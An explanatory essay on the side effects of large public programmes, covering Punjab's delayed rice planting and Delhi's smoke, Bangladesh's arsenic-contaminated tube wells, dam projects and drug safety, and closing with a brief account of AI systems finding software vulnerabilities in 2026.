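In 2009 Punjab tried to slow the loss of groundwater by changing when farmers planted rice. Farmers start rice in small nurseries and then transplant the seedlings into flooded fields. They had been transplanting from mid-May, according to Drishti IAS's *Punjab's Water Law Linked to Air Pollution in Delhi* (2019). At that time the heat is intense and the monsoon is still weeks away, so much of the pumped water evaporates.

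The new law banned sowing in nurseries before 10 May and transplanting before 10 June, by which time the worst of the evaporation is over, as the legal information site Nyaaya explains. The neighbouring state of Haryana passed a similar law. Balwinder-Singh, a crop scientist who studied both laws, has said they are helping to slow the depletion of groundwater.

Planting rice later moved the harvest towards late October and early November, but farmers still had to sow their wheat by about mid-November to get a good yield, so they had less time to clear the fields. Combine harvesters leave behind a lot of rice straw, which gets in the way of ordinary sowing machines and makes poor animal feed. Burning clears a field quickly and costs almost nothing. Farmers had burned straw for decades before the law, but now more of them had to do it within the same few weeks.

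Delhi is about 3 °C colder during the new burning peak than in late October, and the winds are weaker, according to *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires* (Balwinder-Singh, McDonald and colleagues, 2019). The cold, still air keeps smoke near the ground.

Balwinder-Singh and colleagues found that the fires were 39% more intense at their peak after the laws took effect. Delhi's average November level of PM2.5, particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs, was 29% higher than before, the largest increase of any month. More traffic or industry would probably have raised pollution throughout the year, so the timing suggests that the fires were the cause.

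Comparing the years before and after a law can't show how much of the change the law caused. Tianjia Liu, who led a later study of the same delays, told Harvard's engineering school that larger harvests had also contributed to the growth in fires. The fires contributed about 25% of Delhi's pollution in the worst week of one recent winter, according to Health Policy Watch, so the city would have had bad air without them.

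The smoke is a side effect of the way Punjab chose to save water. Charging farmers for electricity or paying them to grow less rice could have saved water without pushing the harvest into November. But charging them would have taken away a benefit, and paying them would have required a new source of money, whereas setting a later planting date cost the state very little.

The studies that measured the law's effect on Delhi's air came a decade or more after it passed. In November 2023, India's Supreme Court advised Punjab to reconsider the law and called for farmers to replace rice with other crops. Simply repealing the law would bring back the early planting that wastes groundwater. Researchers at CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre that grew out of the Mexican programme, have suggested rice varieties that ripen even faster, which would restore the gap before wheat planting. In the long run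 they want farmers to switch to crops that need less water, such as maize, but this is hard while subsidies favour rice.

Punjab recorded 7,206 farm fires in the 2026 season, 41% more than in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike* (2026). The official count in 2021 was far higher, at more than 70,000. These counts are unreliable. Satellites that pass over once in the early afternoon can miss fires that farmers light later in the day. There are also false alarms. By 18 November 2026, inspectors had visited 6,244 fields with reported fires and confirmed burning in only 2,664, according to IANS's *Punjab records more stubble-burning cases than entire 2025 season* (2026).

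Punishment has not solved the problem either. By the same date, Punjab's authorities had opened 2,033 police cases and issued 2,361 fines averaging about 5,000 rupees, but had collected only about a third of the money. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers* that small farmers still burn stubble because the alternatives are expensive.

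### Famine forecasts and early warnings

In the mid-1960s many experts expected mass starvation in Asia. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country depended on American grain. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock predicted that food aid would soon run short and argued that the United States should stop sending it to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. A year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

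These books came too late to inspire the breeding programmes, but the fears behind them were older. According to Gollin and colleagues, donors were motivated by both humanitarian concern and Cold War strategy, and worried that hungry farmers in Asia and Latin America would turn to revolution. The programmes therefore concentrated on wheat and rice, which scientists already knew how to improve, and on irrigated or rainy land, where the returns would be highest. This was the fastest way to produce more food, but it made poorer, drier regions wait.

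Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" describes this choice well, since the need for food left little room for concern about later effects. But the urgency was reasonable. If Gollin and colleagues are even roughly right about the cost of a ten-year delay, withholding the seeds until researchers had studied every side effect would have done great harm.

Some people did anticipate problems. In April 1969 the economist Clifton Wharton published *The Green Revolution: Cornucopia or Pandora's Box?* in the journal Foreign Affairs. He warned that pests or disease could sweep through large areas planted with a single variety, and that bigger harvests could overwhelm storage and transport and push down prices. He also expected farmers with good land and access to credit to pull ahead of poorer ones, which could cause social conflict. Wharton still welcomed the new seeds but wanted governments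 to prepare for the problems their success would bring.

In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 1970, Borlaug said the term "green revolution" could give the false impression that all crops had improved and all farmers had benefited equally. He called the achievement a temporary success that had given humanity a "breathing space" of perhaps three decades, and warned that population growth would cancel it unless birth rates fell. He also rejected the criticism that the new crops had created more problems than they solved, because he thought the problems of abundance were much better than famine.

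Most of Wharton's warnings proved correct. Dealing with pests and disease was part of breeders' work, and they made later varieties more resistant. No one had a similar responsibility for poorer farmers, and governments often gave the most help to those who were already doing well. Borlaug was right that the gains were uneven, but birth rates fell in most of the developing world, and the study by Gollin and colleagues suggests his crops helped lower them.

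Neither man made falling groundwater in Punjab a central concern. At the time, water leaking from irrigation canals had raised the water table in much of the region, waterlogging fields and leaving salt in the soil. Engineers recommended more pumping as a remedy.

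## Tube wells and arsenic in Bangladesh

Rural families in Bangladesh had long drunk from ponds and other surface water full of germs, and many of their children died of diarrhoea. After independence in 1971, UNICEF and the government's Department of Public Health Engineering began installing tube wells for drinking water. A tube well is a pipe about 5 cm wide, sunk into the ground and topped with an iron hand pump. The water it brings up rarely contains faecal bacteria.

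The wells were cheap, and households liked having water at home and regarded a well as a status symbol. UNICEF paid for up to a million, and from the 1980s private firms sold millions more. Estimates of the total range from 6 to 12 million. By the early 2000s about 97% of rural people had access to water with few bacteria, according to *Toxic torts* (Atkins, Hassan and Dunn, 2006).

Deaths in the first year of life fell from 151 per 1,000 births in 1960 to 83 in 1996, and deaths before age five from 247 to 112. Atkins and colleagues credit the wells with at least part of this decline. It's impossible to tell how much from national figures alone, because they start more than a decade before the programme and other health measures were spreading too. Better evidence came after 2000, when many families stopped using their wells.

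### How arsenic got into the water

The arsenic in Bangladesh's groundwater is natural. Rivers carry sediment into the delta, and iron oxides in the sediment pick up arsenic from the river water on the way. Once the sediment is buried, the water around it loses oxygen, and the iron oxides start to dissolve and release the arsenic.

Kinniburgh and Smedley (2001) favour this explanation in *Arsenic contamination of groundwater in Bangladesh*, the report of a national survey by the British Geological Survey (BGS) and the Bangladeshi government. They think the release probably happened thousands of years ago. They found no evidence for the rival theory that pumping for irrigation had lowered the water table and let air reach arsenic-bearing minerals. The wells therefore exposed people to arsenic that was already in the groundwater.

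Most tube wells draw from depths of 10 to 50 metres, where the sediment is young and often contaminated. Water from below 150 metres is usually safe. Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that a family can't judge its well by a neighbour's. About 88% of contaminated wells lie within 100 metres of a clean one.

Arsenic has no colour, taste or smell. Dark patches on the skin and hard lumps on the palms and soles typically appear after about ten years of exposure, and cancers after more than twenty (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, 2000). A village could therefore drink from a contaminated well for years and see only the benefit of fewer children with diarrhoea.

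The standard tests of the time didn't include arsenic, so they couldn't have detected the problem earlier. UNICEF's usual defence is that nobody had ever found arsenic in geological formations like those of Bangladesh. But WHO's drinking-water guidelines already listed arsenic as a hazard.

### The discovery

In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients with arsenic skin lesions in the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. They had been drinking from tube wells. By 1987 several patients had come from Bangladesh, which has similar geology.

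Bangladesh officially recognised the problem in 1993, when government engineers found arsenic in four wells in the village of Chamagram, near the Indian border. Doctors identified the country's first eight patients there a year later, according to *Nutritional Status among the Children of Age Group 5-14 Years*. The wells of the 1970s were sunk before anyone had reported the danger, but households and firms sank a large share of the rest after the first cases in West Bengal.

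Early surveys concentrated on places with known arsenic contamination and produced alarming figures, such as 91% of wells over the legal limit in one village. The British Geological Survey and the government instead sampled 3,534 wells across 61 of the 64 districts, mostly in 1998 and 1999. Bangladesh's legal limit for arsenic is 50 micrograms per litre (µg/L), and the WHO recommends no more than 10 µg/L.

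| | Above 50 µg/L | Above 10 µg/L |
|---|---|---|
| Wells less than 150 metres deep | 27% | 46% |
| Deeper wells | 1% | 5% |
| People exposed (estimate) | 35 million | 57 million |

In the worst district, Chandpur, 90% of wells were over the national limit, while eight districts had none.

### A cheap measurement that was nobody's job

The arsenic was already in the ground, and a chemist could have found it by testing well water, whereas forecasting the return of mpox or the spread of vaccine-derived polio required predicting how viruses and people would behave. If 27% of shallow wells are over the limit, ten chosen at random from across the country have about a 96% chance of including at least one that is (1 − 0.73¹⁰). Finding out which wells were safe would have taken far more work but was also feasible. In one village, ten people with a portable instrument tested and mapped 239 wells in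 six days.

The poisoning was a side effect, because tested or deeper wells could have supplied water with few germs and little arsenic. Deeper wells cost about $800 each, compared with $200 for a shallow one, but testing could have shown where they were needed. An AI system with an impact penalty would also have failed to account for the poisoning if its model of the world had left out arsenic.

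None of the many organisations involved took responsibility for checking the water for poisons that nobody had reported yet. UNICEF and the government counted people with access to "safe" water, and they classed any tube well as safe, whatever its water contained. By 1997, four years after the discovery at Chamagram, UNICEF reported that it had passed its goal of supplying 80% of the population. Private owners had even less reason to test clear water that made nobody ill.

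In 1992, two British Geological Survey scientists surveyed groundwater in part of Bangladesh for the British government's aid agency, as part of an irrigation project. They tested for 31 trace elements but not for arsenic, so they missed the contamination.

Binod Sutradhar, a carpenter with painful growths on his hands and feet, sued the BGS's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, in a test case for hundreds of other patients. His lawyers argued that the 1992 report dealt with potentially toxic trace elements, and that competent scientists should have known arsenic might be present. They told Times Higher Education that some scientists had raised suspicions in the late 1980s. The research council answered that nobody had asked the BGS to check whether the water was fit to drink, and that no reasonable researcher would have tested for arsenic there without a special reason.

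The High Court allowed the case to go to trial, but in 2004 the Court of Appeal stopped it by two votes to one. Lord Justice Clarke dissented because he thought there was an arguable case. He gave weight to evidence that Bangladesh's government relied heavily on foreign organisations for data, so the BGS could have expected officials to use its report.

In July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected Sutradhar's appeal and called the claim hopeless. According to the summary on the legal portal InforMEA, the judges found that the BGS had no connection with the drinking-water programme and owed the people of Bangladesh no duty to test for anything. The BGS report listed the elements it had tested for and did not mention arsenic, so nobody could reasonably take it as a statement that the water was free of it.

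The judges in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* added that negligence would be hard to prove even if such a duty existed, because the BGS had only failed to question "the current orthodoxy that it was unnecessary to test for arsenic". Judging scientists by the normal practice of their profession is fair to the individual, but it leaves no one liable for a mistake that the whole profession makes.

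The ruling decided only whether the BGS was liable. Bangladeshi officials had first thought of suing UNICEF, but it has legal immunity as part of the United Nations. Campaigners had more success against their own government. In August 2005, the Supreme Court in Dhaka ordered the government to carry out its existing plan for dealing with arsenic.

### How many people has arsenic killed?

Smith and colleagues called the contamination the largest poisoning of a population in history. They estimated that 35 to 77 million people were at risk, but this range includes everyone in regions where some wells were contaminated, whether or not they drank contaminated water. The survey's estimate that 35 million people were drinking water with arsenic above the national limit is more useful.

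Smith and colleagues also warned that one in ten people who drink water with 500 µg/L of arsenic for a long time may eventually die of cancer. They based this on studies from Taiwan and Chile, where exposure had started earlier. In Bangladesh's national survey, fewer than 2% of wells had that much. The US National Research Council estimated a combined cancer risk of about one in 100 at 50 µg/L. Among 35 million people, that risk would mean 350,000 cancers. The true number could be higher because these people were drinking more than 50 µg/L, or lower because many later changed wells.

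The best direct evidence comes from the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study (HEALS), which has followed thousands of adults in Araihazar, east of Dhaka, since 2000. In 2010 its researchers linked about 20% of deaths in the group to arsenic. People whose water contained more than 150 µg/L of arsenic were nearly 70% more likely to die during the study than those whose water contained less than 10 µg/L. Medical Xpress' *New study links 1 in 5 deaths in Bangladesh to arsenic* (2010) applied the result to the whole country, although the study covered only one area.

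Even for Araihazar, the estimate may be too high. Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019) point out in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* that villages there with clean wells had 42% more assets on average. Wealthier people tend to live longer anyway, and the 2010 analysis did not adjust for village wealth.

In November 2025 the HEALS team published a follow-up in the medical journal JAMA that partly avoids this problem by tracking changes in each person's exposure, measured by the arsenic in their urine, for up to two decades. According to the Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, people whose levels fell from high to low died of chronic diseases at the same rate as people whose levels had always been low. Larger falls in arsenic went with larger reductions in risk, and people who kept drinking high-arsenic water saw no improvement.

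People who switched may have been richer or more careful about their health, so the recovery may not be entirely due to the water. The recovery was also more complete than the experience in Chile would suggest. Deaths there kept rising for 40 years after the highest exposures began, though exposure was around 500 µg/L, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the follow-up is strong evidence that ending exposure helps even people who have been drinking arsenic for years.

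Children may not recover as fully. Researchers at Columbia found that long exposure lowered children's IQ scores by five to six points, and the damage is probably permanent, according to Columbia Magazine. Buchmann and colleagues caution that earlier research on children in Araihazar could also have confused the effects of arsenic with those of poverty.

### Red wells and green wells

In 1999 the government and international donors began testing about 5 million wells. Workers painted 1.4 million red because they had too much arsenic, and 3.5 million green. They urged families not to drink from the red ones. Awareness of arsenic rose from under 10% of the population in the late 1990s to about 80% by 2004. About a fifth of the population switched to other water sources.

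Smith and colleagues had urged this kind of rapid response and considered the remedy, providing arsenic-free water, "clear-cut." But the paint showed only whether a well contained arsenic, not whether the water a family would drink instead contained germs. A red well in the yard often had fewer germs than the nearest pond. Even a good well has drawbacks if it is farther away, because people tend to use less water when they have to carry it home, and dirty hands and cups contaminate the water they store.

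Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam, later joined by Nina Buchmann, studied what happened to children whose families had a reason to switch water sources. They worked in Barisal, a heavily contaminated southern district where nearly everyone with a bad well had stopped drinking from it by 2009. Because arsenic levels vary almost at random within a village, they could compare neighbours with and without contaminated wells, before and after the campaign. Their sample had 12,277 children in 2,862 households.

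Before the campaign, child mortality was almost the same in households with clean and contaminated wells. Afterwards, children in households with contaminated wells were 46% more likely to die before the age of five than expected from the mortality of their neighbours' children, an extra five deaths per 100 births. Child mortality was falling in the area at the time. In a simpler calculation, it fell by about six percentage points in households with clean wells but only about one point in those with contaminated wells. So the switch seems mainly to have deprived children of an improvement that their neighbours had.

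The 46% figure is imprecise. The study's margin of error runs from about 13% to 80%, and an earlier draft by Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011) put the increase in infant and child deaths at 27%. For babies under one, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers also sampled only households with an adolescent girl, because they had originally collected the data for another purpose.

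Other results support their explanation. Among households told to switch because their wells were over the limit, those with the most arsenic did not lose more children than the rest. This suggests that the advice to switch caused the extra deaths, rather than some hidden difference linked to arsenic. There were also fewer extra deaths where families had more deep wells nearby, although the estimate fell only from 5.4 to 3.9 deaths per 100 births for a household with better access than three quarters of the sample.

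According to Ideas for India, another group of researchers found that the campaign had a good side effect. Mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer, probably because they worried about the water, and infant health improved. This conflicts with Buchmann and colleagues' estimate of higher infant mortality, but not with their much firmer result for children up to age five. Breast milk protects babies from both dirty water and arsenic until they are weaned.

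Buchmann and colleagues went further and argued that arsenic had no measurable effect on how long adults lived in Barisal. They found that after 2000, adults in households with contaminated wells were 27% more likely to die in a given year than their neighbours, and attributed this to the new water sources. But arsenic could explain this equally well. Most wells were 5 to 20 years old in 2000, and arsenic cancers take more than 20 years to appear, so deaths from earlier exposure would have begun to rise at about the same time. The researchers also got ages at death from only 53% of households. The HEALS follow-up, in which people who reduced their exposure lived longer, is better evidence about adults.

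The campaign therefore probably protected adults from arsenic but also led to children's deaths, at least where convenient clean water was lacking. Researchers already knew during the campaign that it might do harm. In 2003 Lokuge and colleagues estimated that abandoning shallow wells would raise a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by 20%. They also calculated that diarrhoea accounted for 7% to 12% of Bangladesh's total burden of disease and arsenic for only 0.3%, though they counted only the effects of arsenic that had strong evidence.

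The government's national arsenic policy, issued a year later, still favored surface water over groundwater, partly because of an unfounded fear that deep wells were contaminated too. The national survey had already found that 99% of the deep wells it tested were within the legal limit, although most of those wells were in the coastal south and may not be typical of the country.

Deep wells are the most promising way to avoid both dangers. *Protective benefits of deep tube wells against childhood diarrhea in Matlab, Bangladesh* (2013) linked them to less diarrhoea among young children. However, few families can afford one, some villages have no usable deep groundwater, and people who share a well still have to carry and store water. In 2015 only 52% of people in Bangladesh used water free of both arsenic and faecal contamination, according to *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking*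 (2021).

The government tested 5.4 million wells between mid-2021 and September 2022 and found 14% over the national arsenic limit, according to Prothom Alo's *14pc tube wells in Bangladesh contain excessive arsenic*. The survey of 1998–1999 had found 27%. The project's director attributed the drop to greater awareness and fewer shallow wells, but the two figures come from different kinds of sample, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The new tests still found more than 750,000 contaminated wells.

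## What was foreseen, what was missed and how far the cases can be trusted

In the campaigns against smallpox, polio and malaria, experts described the main side effect before it became serious. In Bangladesh, nobody seems to have warned about arsenic before engineers sank the first tube wells. The Green Revolution falls in between, because early observers foresaw several problems but paid little attention to the loss of groundwater.

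The table shows how many years passed between the step that caused each side effect and people noticing it. For mpox, that step was the end of smallpox vaccination.

| Campaign | Main side effect | Who foresaw it, and when | Years until people noticed | Reversible? | Did anyone keep watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Larger mpox outbreaks | Global Commission, 1980; Fine and colleagues, 1988 | About 16 to the first large outbreak, 25 to a good measurement | Partly, with a newer vaccine | WHO's intensive surveillance ended in 1986 |
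| Polio | Type 2 outbreaks from vaccine virus | GPEI's planners, before the 2016 switch | Under 1 for the first outbreaks, about 3 for their scale | In principle, but outbreaks continue | Yes, but test results came late |
| Malaria | DDT-resistant mosquitoes | WHO's planners by 1955, from experience in Greece | About 7 | Countries could switch insecticides | Partly, but research shrank |
| Green Revolution | Falling groundwater in northwest India | Not Wharton or Borlaug, who warned of other problems in 1969–1970 | At most about 40 | Slowly, if farmers pump less | Satellites did from 2002 |
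| Tube wells | Arsenic poisoning | Apparently nobody before the first wells | About 20 | Largely for adults who change wells, probably not for children | Testing began only in the 1990s |

### How the forecasts went wrong

The forecasts for mpox and polio were broadly right about what would happen, but Fine and colleagues missed the sexual route of mpox transmission, and GPEI's forecasters badly underestimated the scale of the polio outbreaks. The malaria planners did better at predicting resistance, but they were not ready for what happened in Sri Lanka after spraying stopped.

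All three campaigns lost some of their ability to respond to these harms. WHO's advisers decided that the world no longer needed its reserve of smallpox vaccine, Nigeria lost some of its capacity for large polio campaigns, and malaria specialists had few successors. It is fair to say that the harm from mpox grew because people stopped looking once the campaign had succeeded, but polio laboratories kept testing samples, and Sri Lanka's health service found the new malaria cases.

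The Green Revolution's water problems are harder to classify as foreseen or missed. Engineers in Punjab worried about rising groundwater, but the long-term danger turned out to be falling groundwater. *Dams and Development*, a review of the world's large dams by the World Commission on Dams, describes irrigation projects where planners correctly expected the water table to rise but misjudged when. At the Chashma project in Pakistan, farmers switched to thirsty crops such as rice and sugarcane while water was plentiful. The water table rose faster than planners had expected, and the project needed drainage earlier. Planners often left drainage out of such projects because its benefits came so late that it looked like a poor investment.

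This record of foresight probably looks better than it was, because a warning is easy to find once the harm has happened. Other warnings from the same campaigns were wrong or overstated. The Paddocks considered India beyond saving from famine. Modellers worried about leftover vials of polio vaccine, which proved a minor source of outbreaks. At Pakistan's Tarbela dam, silt took up 18% of the usable storage in 25 years, less than predicted. Planners had to choose among many warnings without knowing which would come true, and nobody has counted the ones they were right to ignore.

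### What caused the harms

Most of the harms had one or more of five causes: the loss of some protection, adaptation by living things, changes in people's behaviour, a quantity that nobody measured, and a remedy that itself did damage.

Lost protection contributed to the polio outbreaks and the return of mpox, and perhaps to Sri Lanka's malaria epidemic. This loss is fairly easy to forecast, mostly from births and vaccination records. By 2010 only 24.5% of people in the Congo had a smallpox vaccination scar, according to Sklenovská and Van Ranst, and a demographer could have predicted roughly that figure in 1980. Predicting what a virus will do among unprotected people is much harder.

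Mpox and polio look like similar problems, but the viruses came from different sources. The monkeypox virus already lived in wild animals, and ending vaccination removed a barrier between it and people. The type 2 poliovirus came from the campaign's own vaccine. GPEI could have prevented many of the later outbreaks by stopping the existing ones before it withdrew the type 2 strain from the vaccine, whereas WHO had no way to remove monkeypox from wild animals.

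Mosquitoes adapted to DDT, and the weakened poliovirus used in the vaccine regained its strength. Both kinds of adaptation become more likely as a campaign grows, so they are hard to detect in a small trial. Suppose a vaccine virus regains its strength in one child in a million. A trial with 10,000 children would have about a 1% chance of including even one case, but a campaign that reached 100 million children would produce about 100.

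People also change their behavior in response to interventions. Punjab's farmers pumped more water when electricity was free, and some governments delayed their response to polio while they waited for a better vaccine. Flood control can make people less careful. The World Commission on Dams describes people who neglected their drains because the reservoir upstream had not overflowed for years and they felt safe. When a flood came, the water drained away slowly and the crops died. In Poland, the floods of 1997 covered half as much land as those of 1934 but reached three times as many buildings.

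The US federal government spent $38 billion on flood control between 1960 and 1985. Adjusted for inflation, average flood damage still rose from $2.8 billion a year in 1934–1963 to $4.6 billion in 1964–1993. A richer country has more property to lose, so dams did not necessarily cause the increase. The Army Corps of Engineers estimates that its dams and levees have prevented $387 billion in damage since 1928, but it has no figure for the damage in places where they encouraged people to build.

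Arsenic and falling groundwater both went unmeasured for years. Tests at the start would have revealed the arsenic, but a single measurement of Punjab's groundwater in 1965 would have shown nothing wrong, because the level fell gradually. Planners can check for problems like arsenic before they begin, but detecting a gradual decline requires measuring for decades.

Several remedies caused harm too. The outbreak vaccine started new polio outbreaks. Punjab's planting law, meant to save groundwater, worsened Delhi's smoke. In Bangladesh, painting arsenic-contaminated wells red led some families to use water with more germs. In Punjab and Bangladesh, officials tried to improve one quantity and made another worse. Punjab's law partly harmed people outside the state, in Delhi, while the remedy in Bangladesh harmed the same families it was supposed to help.

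These causes overlap too much for a simple count to show which matters most. The polio outbreaks alone involved four of the five.

### Large successes with milder side effects

The five campaigns are well known partly because their side effects were striking, so they may give a misleading picture of large successes in general. Salt iodisation is a useful comparison because it is also a health measure for whole populations, but few people outside medicine have heard of its side effects.

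A lack of iodine during pregnancy can harm the baby's brain development, and many countries prevent this by adding iodine to salt. The extra iodine can make the thyroid gland overactive in susceptible people, as *The Broad Effect of Iodine in Graves’ Hyperthyroidism* explains. According to *Global perspectives in endocrinology*, a rapid increase in iodine can cause a temporary rise in this condition, while a gradual increase can reduce it. Salt iodisation has halved the risk in Denmark.

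*Iodine intake in human nutrition* describes an official Danish programme that began tracking thyroid disease in Aalborg and Copenhagen in 1997, three years before Denmark made iodine compulsory in household salt and in the salt used for bread. By 2004–2005 the median level of iodine in people's urine had risen from 61 to 101 µg/L, though some groups still got too little.

Thirteen other countries had excessive iodine levels in 2020, although salt is not the only source of iodine and may not be the cause in all of them. A government can correct an excess by putting less iodine in next year's salt, which is much easier than correcting a badly timed vaccine withdrawal or the spread of a seed that farmers can save and sell.

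Rinderpest, a deadly viral disease of cattle, is another candidate for a success with few side effects. In 2011 it became the second disease to be eradicated, after smallpox. But peste des petits ruminants (PPR), a disease of sheep and goats caused by a related virus, has since spread to new areas. PPR can kill up to 90% of the animals in a herd and causes direct losses of about $2 billion a year, according to Karam, Aljasem and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic and vaccination challenges in the PPR pre-eradication era*.

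Banyard, Wang and Parida (2014), in *Peste des Petits Ruminants Virus, Eastern Asia*, suggested that rinderpest eradication might have helped peste des petits ruminants (PPR) to spread. Sheep and goats that caught rinderpest gained some protection against PPR, and farmers had used rinderpest vaccine to protect them against it. Both sources of protection disappeared with rinderpest. Banyard and colleagues listed other possible reasons for the rise in reported PPR, including larger herds, more trade and better detection.

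A third version of the theory is that vaccinated cattle passed the rinderpest vaccine virus to nearby sheep and goats, protecting them. *Peste Des Petits Ruminants Virus Infection of Small Ruminants* cites a laboratory experiment that counts against this, in which the dangerous virus spread between animals but the vaccine virus did not. The experiment does not count against the two explanations from Banyard and colleagues. The role of rinderpest eradication therefore remains uncertain, and there is no before-and-after measurement for PPR like the one for mpox in Kole.

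Ending rinderpest also changed the landscape of the Serengeti in East Africa. After people brought the disease under control there in the early 1960s, wildebeest multiplied and ate more of the grass that fuelled fires. With fewer fires, more trees grew. *A Disease-Mediated Trophic Cascade in the Serengeti* (Holdo, Sinclair and colleagues, 2009) found that the change also affected how much carbon the land stored. According to *Disease and the Dynamics of Food Webs*, the study used 44 years of records and compared this explanation with the effects of elephants and rainfall. The change was large, but it was a task consequence because any method of ending rinderpest would have freed the wildebeest from it.

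Veterinary agencies hope to eradicate PPR by 2030 and have already asked whether related viruses could spread once it is gone. Karam and colleagues trace this question partly to experience with smallpox and mpox. They also report that at least seven laboratories still hold rinderpest virus without inspection, so some lessons of smallpox have had less effect.

### When nobody looks

A programme may have few known side effects because few people looked for them. Conservationists have carried out more than 1,500 successful eradications of invasive species, such as rats, on more than 960 islands. *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016) found that removing invasive mammals had harmed seven native species. The removals had also lowered the official extinction risk of four threatened species and raised it for none. But according to *Decadal change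 in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, researchers still rarely monitor anything except whether the invasive species is gone, so seven is the minimum number of native species harmed.

Public health has the same weakness. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues say in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions* (2022) that researchers have largely overlooked the harms such interventions can do.

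One response is a "dark logic model", which sets out in advance how a programme might do harm. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* developed one before its trial of local "alcohol health champions" began, by considering how organisations might interact in unexpected ways, comparing similar programmes and consulting people who knew the area. Such a model gives evaluators specific harms to check for, but it could still omit a hazard that nobody thinks of, as nobody thought of arsenic in Bangladesh.

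### A count across 87 dams

A large set of projects, including ordinary ones, would be a better guide to how often planners miss side effects. The World Commission on Dams collected data on the ecological effects of 87 dams around the world. Planners had failed to anticipate almost 60% of the effects, mostly because their studies were inadequate. About two thirds of all the recorded effects were harmful.

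The share of effects that planners missed fell from 79% for dams of the 1950s to 61% for those of the 1970s and 36% for those of the 1990s. The commission credits the spread of environmental impact assessments. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may be due to newer dams having had less time to show their effects. When the review came out in 2000, the newest dams had been running for less than ten years, and slow or unexpected effects may not have appeared yet. The 1990s figure is also based on only 12 of the 87 dams.

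Planners did not usually prevent the effects they had anticipated. They tried to reduce fewer than a quarter of them, or about 10% of all effects. In the 47 projects that recorded the results, about 20% of these measures worked well, 40% worked moderately well and 40% failed. If those projects were typical, measures worked well for only about 2% of all effects (10% × 20%). Choosing a different site or design worked better than managing the damage afterwards.

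Planners foresaw the main side effect in three of the five historical campaigns. That is a better record than the dam planners had, but the comparison is unfair to them because the commission counted every recorded ecological effect, while the table above includes only one side effect per campaign. Historians have also searched the records of the famous campaigns for early warnings much more thoroughly than anyone has searched those of ordinary dams.

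### The choice of reference class

Anyone forecasting from past cases has to decide which cases to use. Any new project belongs to many classes at once, and these may have very different records. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious when probability is defined as how often something happens, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects the other main accounts of probability too.

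Medicines are a good example because regulators track them after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. The study found that 32% of them later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal from the market, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or an official safety communication. The median time to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years, according to the medical reporter Janet Fricker.

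Suppose the FDA has just given a new cancer drug accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug before the evidence of its benefit is complete. The record for new medicines in general suggests a 32% chance of a later safety event. The same study found more safety events among medicines with accelerated approval, which suggests a higher chance for this drug.

Evidence from a narrower class of drugs suggests the opposite. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Six received new boxed warnings, four were the subject of safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons. That makes at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, since some may have been counted more than once.

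So the estimated risk is above 32% using one reasonable class and 23% or less using another. Some of the cancer drugs had been on sale for a shorter time, which may explain part of the difference. The definition of harm matters even more. When the researchers included less serious new warnings, the share of cancer drugs with a safety action rose to 69%.

Narrowing the reference class makes the past cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem of choosing a class shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once, but that statistics alone cannot solve it for a single case. A regulator with hundreds of drugs can check whether its forecasts are right on average. A project to end cancer with AI would be a single case, and a forecaster could reasonably compare it with eradication campaigns, new drugs or large software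 projects.

The five historical campaigns are a small, biased sample. Someone looking for five successes with serious side effects could find them whether such effects followed half of all large programmes or one in a hundred. The cases are also not independent, since WHO had a leading part in three of them and the smallpox planners had studied the failure to eradicate malaria.

The cases are much better evidence about what can happen and how. One well-documented example is enough to show that a popular, well-funded programme with an effective tool can do serious harm. The polio outbreaks show in detail how a plan can fail after its planners have identified the main risk, and that explanation would hold even if no other campaign had failed the same way.

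To learn how often large successes do serious harm, researchers would have to choose the programmes before looking at their side effects, and then search all of them equally hard for harm. The study of 222 medicines came close, because it also included the two thirds of medicines that had no later safety event.

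## AI systems on large tasks in 2026, and how they differ from human campaigns

People did the work in all five historical campaigns. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of finding and fixing security flaws in the world's software, another task that affects billions of people.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the owner never meant to allow, such as copying private data. Someone who finds one can use it to break in or report it to the program's maintainers, who then write a correction called a patch. Both uses depend on the same skill, so a tool that helps defenders will also help any attackers who can get it.

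### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the model was too good at hacking to release to the public. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic (2026) reported at the launch that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

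Six weeks later, the update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, found with about 50 partners. It also said that progress was now limited by how quickly people could check the findings, report them and write patches, rather than by finding flaws.

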